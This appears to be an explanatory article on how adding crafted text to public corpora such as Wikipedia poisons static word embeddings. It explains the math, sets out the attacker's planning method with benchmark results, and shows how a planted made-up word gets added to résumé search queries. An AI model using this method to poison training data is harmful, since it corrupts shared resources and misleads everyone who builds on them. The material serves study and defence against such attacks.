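# How one poisoned word embedding affects search, name recognition and translation

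## Word embeddings and the systems that reuse them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. A program can compare the vectors for "tea" and "coffee" to estimate roughly how close the two words are in meaning, which it could not easily do from their spelling. Training a good table takes a very large body of text, called a corpus, and at least some hours of computing. Many developers instead download a table published by a university or company and build their own search engine or translation tool on top of it.

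Outsiders can change a word's vector in a shared embedding because much of the training text comes from public sources they can add to, such as Wikipedia and Twitter. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this attack by adding short strings of words to a copy of the training text and retraining the embedding. The changed vectors caused a résumé search engine, a name-recognition model and a word translator to make errors the attacker had chosen.

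### Measuring closeness

The idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning goes back to linguists of the 1950s. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is good with garlic and over rice, and has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that it is a leafy green. Word embeddings use the same idea to represent words as vectors, with words that appear in similar contexts close together.

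Here is an invented embedding with three words and three numbers for each:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| tea | (3, 4, 0) |
| coffee | (4, 3, 0) |
| invoice | (5, 0, 12) |

Real tables have between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, and a single number in the list usually has no clear interpretation. Only the comparison between lists matters. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

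cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

To get the dot product of tea and coffee, multiply the numbers position by position and add up: 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squares, which for tea is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, and for coffee also 5. The similarity is therefore 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For tea and invoice the same steps give 15 / (5 × 13), or about 0.23. A value of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they stand at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. (Schuster and colleagues print the formula with a stray square root over the two lengths, evidently a slip, since it would put tea and coffee at 4.8.)

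Sorting the vocabulary by cosine similarity to one word gives that word's nearest neighbours. In a GloVe table that Jurafsky and Martin cite, the closest words to "frog" include "toad", "lizard" and "litoria", a genus of tree frogs. An attacker who can get a word onto such a list can affect the software that uses the list.

### Training without labels

Training programs learn word vectors from text, without being given definitions. SGNS, the skip-gram version of the word2vec software, gives every word a random vector and then works through the corpus. When it reaches the phrase "apricot jam", it moves the vector for "apricot" a little closer to the one for "jam" and a little away from those of a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. (SGNS stores two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its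 role as a neighbour, and usually keeps only the first.) GloVe, the other standard method, first counts how often each pair of words appears close together across the corpus, then fits the vectors to those counts.

Since the right answers come from the text itself, developers need no human annotators and can use as much text as they can find. Schuster and colleagues trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from January 2018 and about 45 million English tweets from October 2018. But the program learns about a word only from the text around it, with no dictionary to correct for misleading text.

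GloVe and SGNS both produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. Contextual encoders such as BERT are larger pretrained models that compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. In *SwiftEmbed*, Lansiaux, Simonet and Wiel (2025) compared the two approaches on "bank". Their static system gave the financial and the riverside "bank" a similarity score of 0.95, while BERT gave 0.15. *Humpty Dumpty* deals with static embeddings, which are faster to train and easier to store, and which many systems use by design.

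### Two training stages

Transfer learning means reusing the results of training on one large dataset in models for other tasks. With embeddings, this happens in two stages. Someone first trains the embedding, a table of word vectors, on a huge unlabelled corpus. A developer then uses that table and a much smaller set of hand-labelled examples to train a downstream model for one task. For name recognition, the examples are sentences in which annotators have marked every company, person and place. The downstream model receives the vectors in place of the words. The developer may keep the table frozen during this second stage or fine-tune it, which means letting its numbers continue to change.

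The default embedding in *Humpty Dumpty* had room for 400,000 words with 100 numbers each, so the first stage can supply the second with up to 40 million trained numbers. This shortens the second stage's training and adds information that the labelled data cannot contain, which helps most with words missing from those data.

Suppose the labelled sentences mark Paris and Madrid as places but never mention Ljubljana. Wikipedia mentions Ljubljana often, in sentences similar to those about other capitals, so the first stage has already put its vector near theirs. A downstream model that associates that region of the embedding with places will then label Ljubljana correctly the first time it appears. The rest of the sentence helps too, but as Schuster and colleagues point out, sentence structure may show that a word is a name without showing what kind, which often depends on which other words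 are close to it in the embedding.

Reusing word embeddings also passes on their errors. Fine-tuning on labelled sentences adjusts the vectors of the words in those sentences, which may correct a bad one. A word that never appears in them keeps its original vector, so any error in that vector will probably remain.

Three uses of embeddings recur throughout the research on this attack:

- **Widening a search query.** A search engine can add the nearest neighbours of each query word to the query, so that a search for "automobile" also finds documents that only mention cars.
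- **Labelling names.** Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and sorts them into types such as company, person or location.
- **Matching words across languages.** A program lines up an English embedding with, for instance, a Spanish one, and takes the Spanish word whose vector lies nearest to an English word as its translation.

Search and translation use the distances between word embeddings almost directly. Name recognition first passes the embeddings through a separately trained model, so it is a harder test of whether a change to an embedding affects the final result.

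### What the attacker can and cannot do

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts new samples or modifies existing ones. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model, for example by changing a picture of a stop sign until the model mistakes it for a speed limit sign. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters and may hand out a tampered pretrained model for others to build on.

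Someone who downloads an embedding can tell whether an attacker has replaced the file by comparing its checksum with the publisher's. The checksums will still match if an honest publisher trained the embedding, by the normal procedure, on text that somebody else had poisoned.

The attacker in *Humpty Dumpty* can only add sequences of at most 11 words each to a public corpus. The attacker does not run the training, cannot alter the finished embedding table, and has no access to the downstream models, but does not need to know in detail how those models work. Schuster and colleagues measure the size of an attack chiefly by the number of added sequences. They also cap how often any single word may appear in those sequences, so that a small attack leaves word frequencies nearly unchanged.

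An attacker benefits from knowing which corpus the victim will use. The researchers argue that this is easy to guess, because few public corpora are large enough and the task narrows the choice further. Wikipedia, for example, suits word translation, and Twitter suits name recognition in tweets. The training method and its settings are usually public too. The researchers also simulated attackers who had only a random tenth of Wikipedia, and others who prepared for the wrong training method. Using the small sample barely weakened the attack. Confusing GloVe with SGNS weakened it considerably, although the chosen words still moved a long way.

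The more doubtful assumption is that the added text stays in place until someone copies the corpus for training. Schuster and colleagues say that public sources are "weakly monitored", which is plausible for Twitter but more debatable for Wikipedia, where volunteers revert many bad edits. They did not test this assumption, but wrote their sequences into the downloaded file, one per line, and shuffled the lines. Their results therefore apply only once the text is in the corpus, and an attacker would still have to get it there. Text from the open web can be poisoned in at least one other way. Vassilev and colleagues describe datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

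### Where static embeddings are still in use

Contextual encoders now give the best results on most language tasks, but some systems still depend on static embeddings, mainly because they take less computation. A contextual encoder has to run a neural network over every query and every document. With static embeddings, a system only has to look up the vector for each word and average them, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond.

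Recent measurements roughly agree on the trade-off. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, built static tables for comparing sentences, intended for devices such as smartphones. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026), in *StaRSE*, built such tables for Russian, an example of a language with plenty of text but few labelled sentence pairs. *SwiftEmbed*, from the emergency medicine department of Lille University Hospital, is a system for answering requests for embeddings within a few milliseconds.

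| Source | What the times measure | Static: time and score | Contextual: time and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wada and colleagues | one English similarity test, ordinary processor | 0.4 s; 83.1 | 52.7 s; 87.2 |
| Malashenko and colleagues | one Russian sentence, ordinary processor | 0.08 ms; 51.2 | 1.43 ms; 53.8 |
| Lansiaux and colleagues | one request, median | 1.12 ms; 60.6 | 45 ms; 67.8 |

The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row. Averaging also obscures some large gaps. Lansiaux and colleagues found their static system better than Sentence-BERT, a widely used contextual encoder, at spotting duplicate texts but far worse at classification (58.9 against 75.2). They recommend it for spotting duplicates but not for classification.

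Unlike GloVe, the tables in these comparisons take their vectors from a larger model that has already been trained. Model2Vec, a popular family of such tables, is made by passing a vocabulary through a sentence transformer, which is a contextual encoder that produces one vector for a whole text, and then reducing the number of dimensions (MinishLab, *Model2Vec Introduction blogpost*, 2024). As Wada and colleagues explain, Model2Vec feeds each word into the encoder without a surrounding sentence and keeps the output as that word's permanent vector. According to MinishLab's *Model2Vec*, the result is up to 50 times smaller than the original model and up to 500 times faster. MinishLab offers its tables for search, classification and removing duplicates from large datasets, and two of them show more than 100,000 downloads each on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. WordLlama, a similar project,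 takes its vectors from the input layer of a large language model.

This difference in origin matters a good deal for poisoning. GloVe fits its vectors to counts from the corpus, so added text changes a GloVe table directly. An attacker who wanted to move a word in a Model2Vec table by adding text would first have to change the larger model through its training data. The method of Wada and colleagues lies somewhere in between. They take 100 sentences containing each word from a corpus of web text, run them through the encoder and average the results. For a rare word, planted sentences could in principle make up a large part of the 100, though Wada and colleagues did not study attacks.

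Tables of the older kind are still available. The fastText library, an extension of word2vec, comes with embeddings for 157 languages. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), who retrained GloVe at Stanford on newer text, still see a place for such vectors where data or computing power is scarce. The 2020 attack applies most directly to these tables. Text that someone adds to Wikipedia today can affect future tables but not one from 2014, and publishers have a reason to train new tables as long as new words keep entering the language.

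## How added text moves a word in the embedding

GloVe and SGNS fit their vectors to how often each word appears near every other word, and they don't use grammar or most word order. Text that an attacker adds to the corpus moves a word by changing those frequencies. An attacker with a copy of the corpus can count the frequencies and estimate the effect before the publisher retrains the embedding.

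### From text to counts

A co-occurrence count records how often two words appear within a few words of each other, a range called the window. Closer pairs count for more. GloVe divides each count by the distance, so a neighbour three words away adds a third of a count. In word2vec, the weight falls linearly with distance, so with a window of five words the neighbours add 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, from nearest to farthest (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015, *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*).

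All the counts for one word make up its row in a table with one column for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 400,000, the row for "coffee" has 400,000 entries. Most are zero because most words never appear near "coffee". In a sample of common words from Wikipedia, Schuster and colleagues found that only about 1% of the entries were above zero. Training compresses each row into roughly 100 numbers.

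### What GloVe fits

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) started from ratios between counts of how often words appear near each other. In a corpus of six billion words, the probability of finding "solid" near "ice" was 8.9 times the probability of finding it near "steam". For "gas", the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for "water", which goes with both, and for "fashion", which goes with neither. These ratios separate ice from steam more clearly than the individual probabilities do. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so if the dot products between vectors match the logarithms of the counts, differences between vectors will reflect the ratios.

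GloVe gives each word two vectors, a word vector w and a context vector c for its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts them to make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ f(X) × (w · c + b + b′ − log X)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. For each pair, X is the co-occurrence count, w is the word vector of one word and c is the context vector of the other. Each word also has a bias term, b or b′, a single number that training adjusts along with the vectors. The bias terms account for how common each word is, so "coffee" does not need a large dot product with "the" just because "the" appears near everything. The bracket is the difference between the fitted value and the natural logarithm of X, and squaring it makes large errors count much more than small ones.

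The factor f(X) sets how much each pair matters:

f(X) = (X / 100)^(3/4) if X is below 100, and 1 otherwise

A pair with a count of 1 has a weight of about 0.03, a pair with a count of 10 has 0.18, and every pair with a count of 100 or more has 1. Pennington and colleagues gave rare pairs little weight because their counts are noisy, and capped the weight so that very frequent pairs would not dominate. Pairs that never occur together, which fill at least three quarters of the table, have a weight of 0 and drop out. (Schuster and colleagues print a looser version of the function, which would jump from about 32 to 100 at the cutoff. They ran the original GloVe software, so their results do not depend on it.)

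Suppose "coffee" and "cup" have a count of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0. If the dot product of their current vectors plus their biases is 2.5, the error is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The weight is 0.30, so the pair contributes 0.075 to J, and training moves the vectors to bring the sum closer to 3.0. If someone adds text that raises the count to 40, the value to match rises to 3.7 and the weight to 0.50. Training will then push the dot product higher than it would have without the added text.

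When training ends, GloVe adds each word's two vectors and outputs the sum. Carlson and colleagues kept the cutoff of 100, the exponent of 3/4 and the ten-word window when they retrained GloVe on newer text.

Schuster and colleagues point out that the part of J involving a word's vector depends entirely on that word's row of counts. If two words had identical rows, training would give them nearly identical vectors, even if they never appeared together. An attacker who can make one word's row resemble another's should therefore be able to bring their vectors together.

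### What SGNS fits

SGNS learns in small steps, without building the table of counts. For each pair that occurs, it raises the dot product w · c and lowers the dot product of w with k randomly drawn words, often five. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that this still amounts to fitting a table derived from the counts.

Take one pair of words and call their dot product x. Let n be the number of times they occur together, and m the number of times they would occur together if the corpus were shuffled at random. Adding up all the steps in which this pair plays a part, SGNS tries to maximise

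n × log σ(x) + k × m × log σ(−x)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with large numbers close to 1. The left-hand term grows when x is large, and the right-hand term grows when x is small. They balance where σ(x) = n / (n + k × m), which gives

x = log(n / m) − log k

The quantity log(n / m) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 when the pair occurs as often as chance predicts and positive when it occurs more often. SGNS thus fits its dot products to a table of PMI values, each lowered by the constant log k. A common simplification, shifted positive PMI, replaces the negative entries with 0.

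Suppose a corpus contains one million pairs, one word occurs in 1,000 of them, another occurs in 2,000, and the two occur together in 20. By chance, they would be expected to occur together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times, so their PMI is log(20 / 2), or 2.30. With k = 5, the target dot product is 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. Adding text with 20 more co-occurrences raises the target to 1.36, and another 20 raise it to 1.73. The second batch adds little more than half as much as the first because a logarithm grows more slowly as its input increases.

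Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its best value independently of the others. Real tables have far fewer dimensions than that. With 100 dimensions and k = 5, the settings that Schuster and colleagues later used, Levy and Goldberg measured a gap of 39% between SGNS's result and the theoretical optimum. When the vectors cannot fit every pair, training fits frequent pairs better because errors on them add more to the loss.

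For a decade it was unclear which compromise SGNS reaches. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaced its objective with a close approximation that can be solved exactly. The solution keeps only the strongest patterns in a table much like the PMI table, one for each dimension of the vectors. On Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic, and the resulting vectors performed much like those of ordinary word2vec. The vectors therefore follow from the counts, but an attacker who plans with the PMI table alone is using an approximation.

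### Appearing together and keeping the same company

Two words can have similar vectors because they often appear together, like "polar" and "bear". Researchers call this first-order proximity. Two words can also have similar vectors because they appear near the same other words, even if they never appear together, which is called second-order proximity.

"Horrible" and "terrible" illustrate the difference. Both can describe a mistake, a smell or a film, but people seldom use them side by side because one makes the other redundant. In a GloVe embedding that Schuster and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but it came 3,675th when they ranked the vocabulary by PMI with "horrible". Earlier formulas for predicting closeness from counts left out second-order proximity, so they would have missed this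 pair.

GloVe and SGNS combine the two kinds of proximity differently. Levy and colleagues showed this by multiplying out the dot product of two published GloVe vectors. If one word has vectors w and c and the other has w′ and c′, then

(w + c) · (w′ + c′) = (w · c′ + c · w′) + (w · w′ + c · c′)

The products in the first bracket pair a word vector with a context vector. Training fits these products to the co-occurrence count, so the first bracket reflects how often the two words appear together. The second bracket pairs word vectors with each other and context vectors with each other, and reflects how similar the two words' neighbours are. GloVe vectors reflect both roughly equally. SGNS usually keeps only the word vectors, which leaves w · w′, so similarity of neighbours should matter more there.

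A recent experiment shows how strongly shared contexts can shape an embedding. Embeddings tend to arrange the months in a circle, in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) took a PMI-like table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, erased every entry that linked one month directly to another, and recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle, because enough other words, such as "ski" and "beach", tied each month to its season.

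Erasing the links among 12 months changes at most 144 entries and leaves the thousands of others in those rows alone, so its small effect doesn't show that embeddings resist tampering. An attacker who wants to move one word can add entries all along that word's row, including its links to the words that would otherwise keep it near its original position. The rest of the table hardly changes, so the other words stay roughly where they were while the chosen word moves among them.

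### Estimating closeness from counts

The attacker needs a way to predict closeness without retraining the embedding for every possible change, which would take hours each time. Schuster and colleagues used the average of two numbers, both between 0 and 1:

estimated closeness = ½ × (normalised co-occurrence) + ½ × (cosine of the two rows)

Both parts first convert each count X into an association value, log X − B − B′, and replace negative values with 0. B and B′ are larger for common words, so appearing near "the" adds almost nothing. For GloVe, B and B′ are the bias terms from training. For SGNS, the researchers also tried values that turn the expression into shifted positive PMI.

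The normalised co-occurrence is the pair's association value divided by a number that keeps the result at or below 1. That number is the geometric mean of two association values: the one the pair would have if all of the first word's co-occurrences were with the second, and the one it would have if all of the second word's were with the first. The other half of the estimate is the cosine similarity between the two words' long rows of association values, rather than between their short published vectors.

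To test the estimate, Schuster and colleagues drew two sets of 500 words from the 50,000 most common in Wikipedia and compared the estimate with the embedding's cosine similarity for all 250,000 pairs between the sets. The table gives the correlations when the estimate uses bias terms for GloVe and shifted positive PMI for SGNS.

| Embedding | Co-occurrence alone | Cosine of rows alone | Average of both |
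|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| SGNS | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The pattern agrees with the algebra above. The average does best for GloVe, whose vectors mix both kinds of proximity, and the cosine of rows alone does best for SGNS. But the correlations are only moderate, and even 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation in closeness. One likely reason is that comparing rows misses indirect overlap, where two words share no neighbours but their neighbours resemble each other. SGNS picked up this overlap in the artificial data of *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019), but vectors made directly from PMI values did not.

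Showing that an attacker can control an embedding requires changing the text, retraining the embedding and measuring where the word ends up. Even a much higher correlation would not have been enough, because in ordinary text, words on the same topic have similar rows, frequencies and surrounding sentences. A formula might correlate with closeness because it picks up some of these similarities, and still fail when somebody artificially changes only the counts. Schuster and colleagues ran this test on 100 pairs of words and found that increases in the formula's estimate led to roughly proportional increases in cosine similarity in the embedding.

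### Why a new word is easy to place

A four-column example shows how added text changes the cosine between rows. Suppose the columns stand for "cup", "roast", "invoice" and "morning", and "coffee" has the association values (3, 2, 0, 1). The length of this row is √14, or about 3.74. The row for "brellin", an invented word, is empty until someone adds text that contains it.

| Row for "brellin" | Calculation | Cosine with "coffee" |
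|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 / (1 × 3.74) | 0.80 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 5 / (1.41 × 3.74) | 0.94 |
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | 8 / (2.24 × 3.74) | 0.96 |

A single association with "cup" is enough to give "brellin" a similarity of 0.80 to "coffee". Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two rows, not their lengths, so "brellin" can resemble "coffee" without becoming as common. "Brellin" also has no earlier associations that would turn its row in another direction.

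If the word already had a strong association with "invoice", its row might be (0, 0, 4, 0). The additions that raised the similarity of "brellin" to 0.94 would change this row to (1, 1, 4, 0), with a similarity of only 0.31. An attacker would have to add much more text to outweigh the existing association. Real rows have hundreds of thousands of columns, so changing two entries would never bring a new word as close as it does here, but a new word is still easier to move than one with an established association. Schuster and colleagues noticed that, even without an attack, words with very few occurrences sometimes turn up as close neighbours of words they are only faintly connected to.

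PMI adds to this effect because it is biased towards rare words, which Levy and colleagues describe as a well-known weakness. In the invented corpus of one million pairs, a neighbour that occurs in only 10 pairs would appear with the 1,000-pair word 0.01 times by chance. If they appear together just once, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is 4.61, twice the value for the pair that appeared together 20 times. Word2vec softens this bias by drawing rare words more often as random examples, and GloVe by giving small counts little weight.

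The example also shows diminishing returns. The first unit of association raised the similarity by 0.80 and the second by 0.14, while a third would add at most about 0.01. The gains shrink as the row gets closer to the right direction. Association values are also logarithmic, so they grow more slowly than the counts behind them.

Because returns shrink in this way, a simple greedy search works well. At each step, the attacker makes the change that brings the largest gain in estimated closeness per unit of added text, stopping at the goal or at a limit on added text. If returns always diminished, and a few other conditions held, a classical theorem would guarantee at least 63% of the best possible result. Schuster and colleagues do not claim that guarantee, because returns occasionally grow. In the example, an association with "morning" lowers the similarity if it is added third, but raises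 it from 0.96 to 0.98 if it is added fourth. In their searches, nearly all the available gains shrank or stayed the same from one step to the next, so the exceptions were probably too few to matter much.

### Two goals for an attacker

The source word is the word whose vector the attacker wants to move, and a target word is one the attacker wants to move it towards. Schuster and colleagues define two goals for the attacker. In both, Δ is the added text, |Δ| is its size, usually measured as the number of added sequences, and sim(s, t) is the cosine similarity of the words s and t in an embedding trained on the corpus with the added text.

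The rank goal is to make the source word s one of the r nearest neighbours of the target word t, with as little added text as possible:

minimise |Δ|, subject to sim(s, t) ≥ T

The threshold T is the similarity between t and its current r-th nearest neighbour. If the closest neighbour of "coffee" has a similarity of 0.82, another word needs a similarity of at least 0.82 to replace it. This goal suits an attack on a system that uses only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, as search engines do when they expand a query.

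With the proximity goal, the amount of text is fixed and the attacker tries to move the source word as far as possible towards some words and away from others:

maximise [Σ sim(s, p) − Σ sim(s, q)] / (P + Q), subject to |Δ| ≤ limit

Here p runs over the P words that s should move towards, and q over the Q words that it should move away from. An attacker might want a company's name to move towards the names of places and away from those of other companies. In that case, the region of the embedding where the name ends up matters more than its exact rank in any one list.

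The attacker cannot know these similarities before training happens, so the search uses the estimate from the previous section instead. For the rank goal, the researchers aimed somewhat above the estimated threshold, which requires extra text but allows for errors.

### Results on Wikipedia

For their main benchmark, Schuster and colleagues drew 100 pairs of source and target words at random from the 100,000 most common words in the January 2018 Wikipedia. For each pair, they computed up to 1,250 sequences meant to bring the source word closer to the target. They added the sequences to the corpus, trained a new embedding from scratch and recorded the source word's rank among the target's nearest neighbours. Rank 1 is the closest neighbour in the vocabulary of 400,000 words.

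| Embedding | Added sequences | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 dimensions | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| SGNS | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| SGNS | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| CBHS | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
| CBHS | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

The starting ranks are close to the middle of the vocabulary, as expected for words paired at random. After the attack, the typical source word in GloVe was its target's second-nearest neighbour. The average cosine similarity between source and target words rose by 0.64 in GloVe and by 0.50 in SGNS. A 300-dimensional GloVe table was even more vulnerable, with a median rank of 1 and 87 of the 100 source words in the top ten.

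CBHS, another member of the word2vec family, predicts a word from its neighbours instead of the neighbours from the word. Nobody had shown that it fits a table of counts as GloVe and SGNS do. The attack was weakest on CBHS, but when the vocabulary was ranked by closeness to the target word, it still moved the median word from the middle into the nearest few hundred.

The median rank makes the attack on SGNS look somewhat more effective than it was. It improved from 182,550 to 37, but a search engine that adds five neighbours to a query would never reach a word at rank 37. With 1,250 sequences, about two thirds of the SGNS source words stayed outside the top ten, and doubling the text still left about half of them outside. The benchmark was also hard because it used fairly common words with many existing associations. Schuster and colleagues expected attacks on particular applications to need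 less text.

The attack added little text compared with the size of the corpus. Its 1,250 sequences, of up to 11 words each, come to at most 13,750 words. An earlier copy of English Wikipedia that Levy and Goldberg used held about 1.5 billion words and punctuation marks, so the additions would make up fewer than ten in every million. Such a small share can be enough because the attack changes only which words appear near one particular word.

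The researchers also ran the attack with each half of the closeness estimate on its own. Against GloVe, raising only direct co-occurrence gave a median rank of 3, and raising only the similarity of the rows gave 4. Raising both gave a median rank of 2 and put 72 words in the top ten, compared with 61 and 63 for the separate halves. Against SGNS, raising only direct co-occurrence left the median word at rank 1,079, and only 7 of 100 words reached the top ten. These results are good evidence for the account of the two methods given above because they come from changing the text, not from comparing existing words.

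For SGNS, a formula's correlation with closeness was a poor guide to how well it worked for planning attacks. Rows of shifted positive PMI had correlated with closeness at 0.47, and rows calculated with GloVe's bias terms at only 0.29. Yet attacks planned with GloVe's terms brought the median word to rank 37, while attacks planned with shifted positive PMI brought it only to rank 226. Schuster and colleagues were surprised that GloVe's terms worked on SGNS at all.

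### When the attacker has less information

The table gives the results for attackers who had only a random tenth of Wikipedia's articles, with the limit still at 1,250 added sequences.

| Attacker prepares for | Victim trains | Median rank after | Pairs reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, same settings | GloVe | 2 | 79 |
| GloVe, different settings | GloVe | 2 | 75 |
| SGNS | GloVe | 110 | 11 |
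| GloVe | SGNS | 152 | 19 |

The figure of 79 is higher than the 72 for the full corpus, but the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. The sample probably worked so well because a random tenth of the articles contains most words in roughly the same proportions as the whole. The calculations also ran about ten times faster on the sample, so Schuster and colleagues suggest that an attacker might prefer it.

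The attacks prepared for one method and tested on the other used only the cosine of rows, so the fairest comparison for GloVe is an attack with the same restriction and a tenth of the corpus. That attack reached a median rank of 7 on GloVe, compared with 110 for the attack prepared for SGNS. On SGNS, the median rank worsened from 37 to 152 when the attack was prepared for GloVe, although part of that loss may come from the smaller sample. GloVe and SGNS weight distance differently, were run with different window sizes here, and output different combinations of vectors, so a change that suits one is unlikely to be the best for the other. Most of the words still moved well over 100,000 places, but few came close enough to affect a system that uses only the nearest ten.

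The researchers also tested a victim who trained on more text than the attacker expected. The victim combined part of Wikipedia with a similar amount of web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while the attacker prepared with Wikipedia alone. The researchers reduced the number of added sequences to 250, in proportion to this smaller corpus. The median rank was again 2, and 68 of 100 source words reached the top ten, so mixing in another source of similar size offered little protection.

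### From a training file to a public website

The researchers added their text directly to the training file, so the benchmark doesn't estimate how much of it would stay on a live website or survive the publisher's cleaning and any filters. Losing any of the added sequences would weaken the attack.

With word2vec, which goes through the corpus in order, the attack was much more effective when the added sequences came at the end of the file. The SGNS figures above come from the shuffled file, so they do not depend on this advantage.

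Publishers' choices can also affect how easily added text moves a word. The benchmark limited the vocabulary to 400,000 words but set no minimum number of appearances. For their new Wikipedia and newswire tables, Carlson and colleagues left out words that appeared fewer than 20 times, so a made-up word would need at least 20 surviving appearances to receive a vector. They also included two copies of a newswire archive covering 1994 to 2010, which together made up about three quarters of that corpus by size. Outsiders cannot edit old news reports as they can edit Wikipedia. An attacker would have to outweigh the many associations that the archive supplies for an established word. The archive has none for a word invented today, so that word's row would reflect little besides the attacker's own text.

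Wikipedia also lets people change or delete existing text, but this ability made little difference to the attack when Schuster and colleagues tested it. They used three pairs of words that recall the slogans in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: "war" and "peace", "freedom" and "slavery", and "ignorance" and "strength". In one version the attacker could only add text, and in the other the attacker could also replace words near the source word with random ones. The estimated closeness for "war" and "peace" was 0.219 in both versions, and for "ignorance" and "strength" it was 0.267 with additions alone and 0.264 with both. The researchers write that the attacker who can delete has a slight advantage, but in their figures additions alone did marginally better for two pairs and equally well for the third.

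## Search: how a made-up word enters an expanded query

A search engine that only matches exact words will miss a résumé that contains "sysadmin" when a recruiter types "devops", even though the two jobs overlap. Query expansion reduces this problem by adding related words to the query. If the engine takes those words from an embedding, an attacker who has moved a word in that embedding can choose one of the words added.

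### From a query to an expanded query

Suppose a recruiter searches for "senior devops". In the simplest version of the method, the engine works in four steps:

1. It splits the query into words and looks up the vector for each one.
2. It finds each word's K nearest neighbours in the embedding, where K is a number that the developer chooses.
3. It adds those neighbours to the query. With K = 2, the query might become "senior devops junior lead sysadmin kubernetes".
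4. It scores every document against the longer query and lists the highest scores first.

If a made-up string is among the K nearest neighbours of "devops", the engine adds it in step 3 to every query that contains "devops". The recruiter types an ordinary query and may never see the expanded one.

Researchers published several versions of this method in 2016, and the details affect how much a planted neighbour could achieve. Roy, Paul and colleagues (2016), in *Using Word Embeddings for Automatic Query Expansion*, collected the neighbours of all the query words and ranked them by their average similarity to the whole query:

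Sim(t, Q) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ t · q

Here t is the vector of a candidate word, q stands for the vector of each query word in turn, and |Q| is the number of query words. A string with a similarity of 0.9 to "devops" but 0.1 to "senior" averages 0.5, so a word with a similarity of 0.6 to both would rank above it.

Roy and colleagues also gave the original query 55 to 65% of the total weight and divided the rest among the added words. Their best settings for this version added 80 to 120 words. If a two-word query keeps 60% of the weight and gains 100 words, each original word has a weight of 0.3 and each added word about 0.004, so one planted string would have little influence on the search.

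Diaz, Mitra and Craswell (2016), in *Query Expansion with Locally-Trained Word Embeddings*, compared published embeddings with small ones trained separately for each query on related documents. In a general news embedding, the nearest neighbours of "cut" included "squeeze", "reduce" and "slash". In one trained on documents about a gasoline tax, its nearest neighbours included "tax", "deficit" and "budget", which are more useful to someone searching for news about tax cuts.

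The table compares both approaches with searches that used no expansion. Roy and colleagues measured average precision, while Diaz and colleagues measured the quality of the first ten results, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and collection | Original query | Neighbours from one general embedding | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, news | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.330 |
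| Roy and colleagues, web pages | 0.145 | 0.172 | 0.192 |
| Diaz and colleagues, news | 0.467 | 0.472 | 0.517 |
| Diaz and colleagues, web pages | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.258 |

Diaz and colleagues found that the best alternative was an embedding trained for the query, while Roy and colleagues found that it was RM3, an older method that runs a first search and takes extra words from the top results. RM3 does not use an embedding, so a poisoned one could not affect it.

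An attacker's chances also depend on which text the embedding was trained on. Roy and colleagues trained theirs on the documents they searched, as did Kuzi, Shtok and Kurland (2016) in *Query Expansion Using Word Embeddings*. Kuzi and colleagues found that expansion significantly improved on the original query. Text added to Wikipedia would not affect such a system unless it searched Wikipedia. Diaz and colleagues tested general embeddings, including GloVe tables trained on Wikipedia and news, which are closer to the kind of system that the 2020 attack targets.

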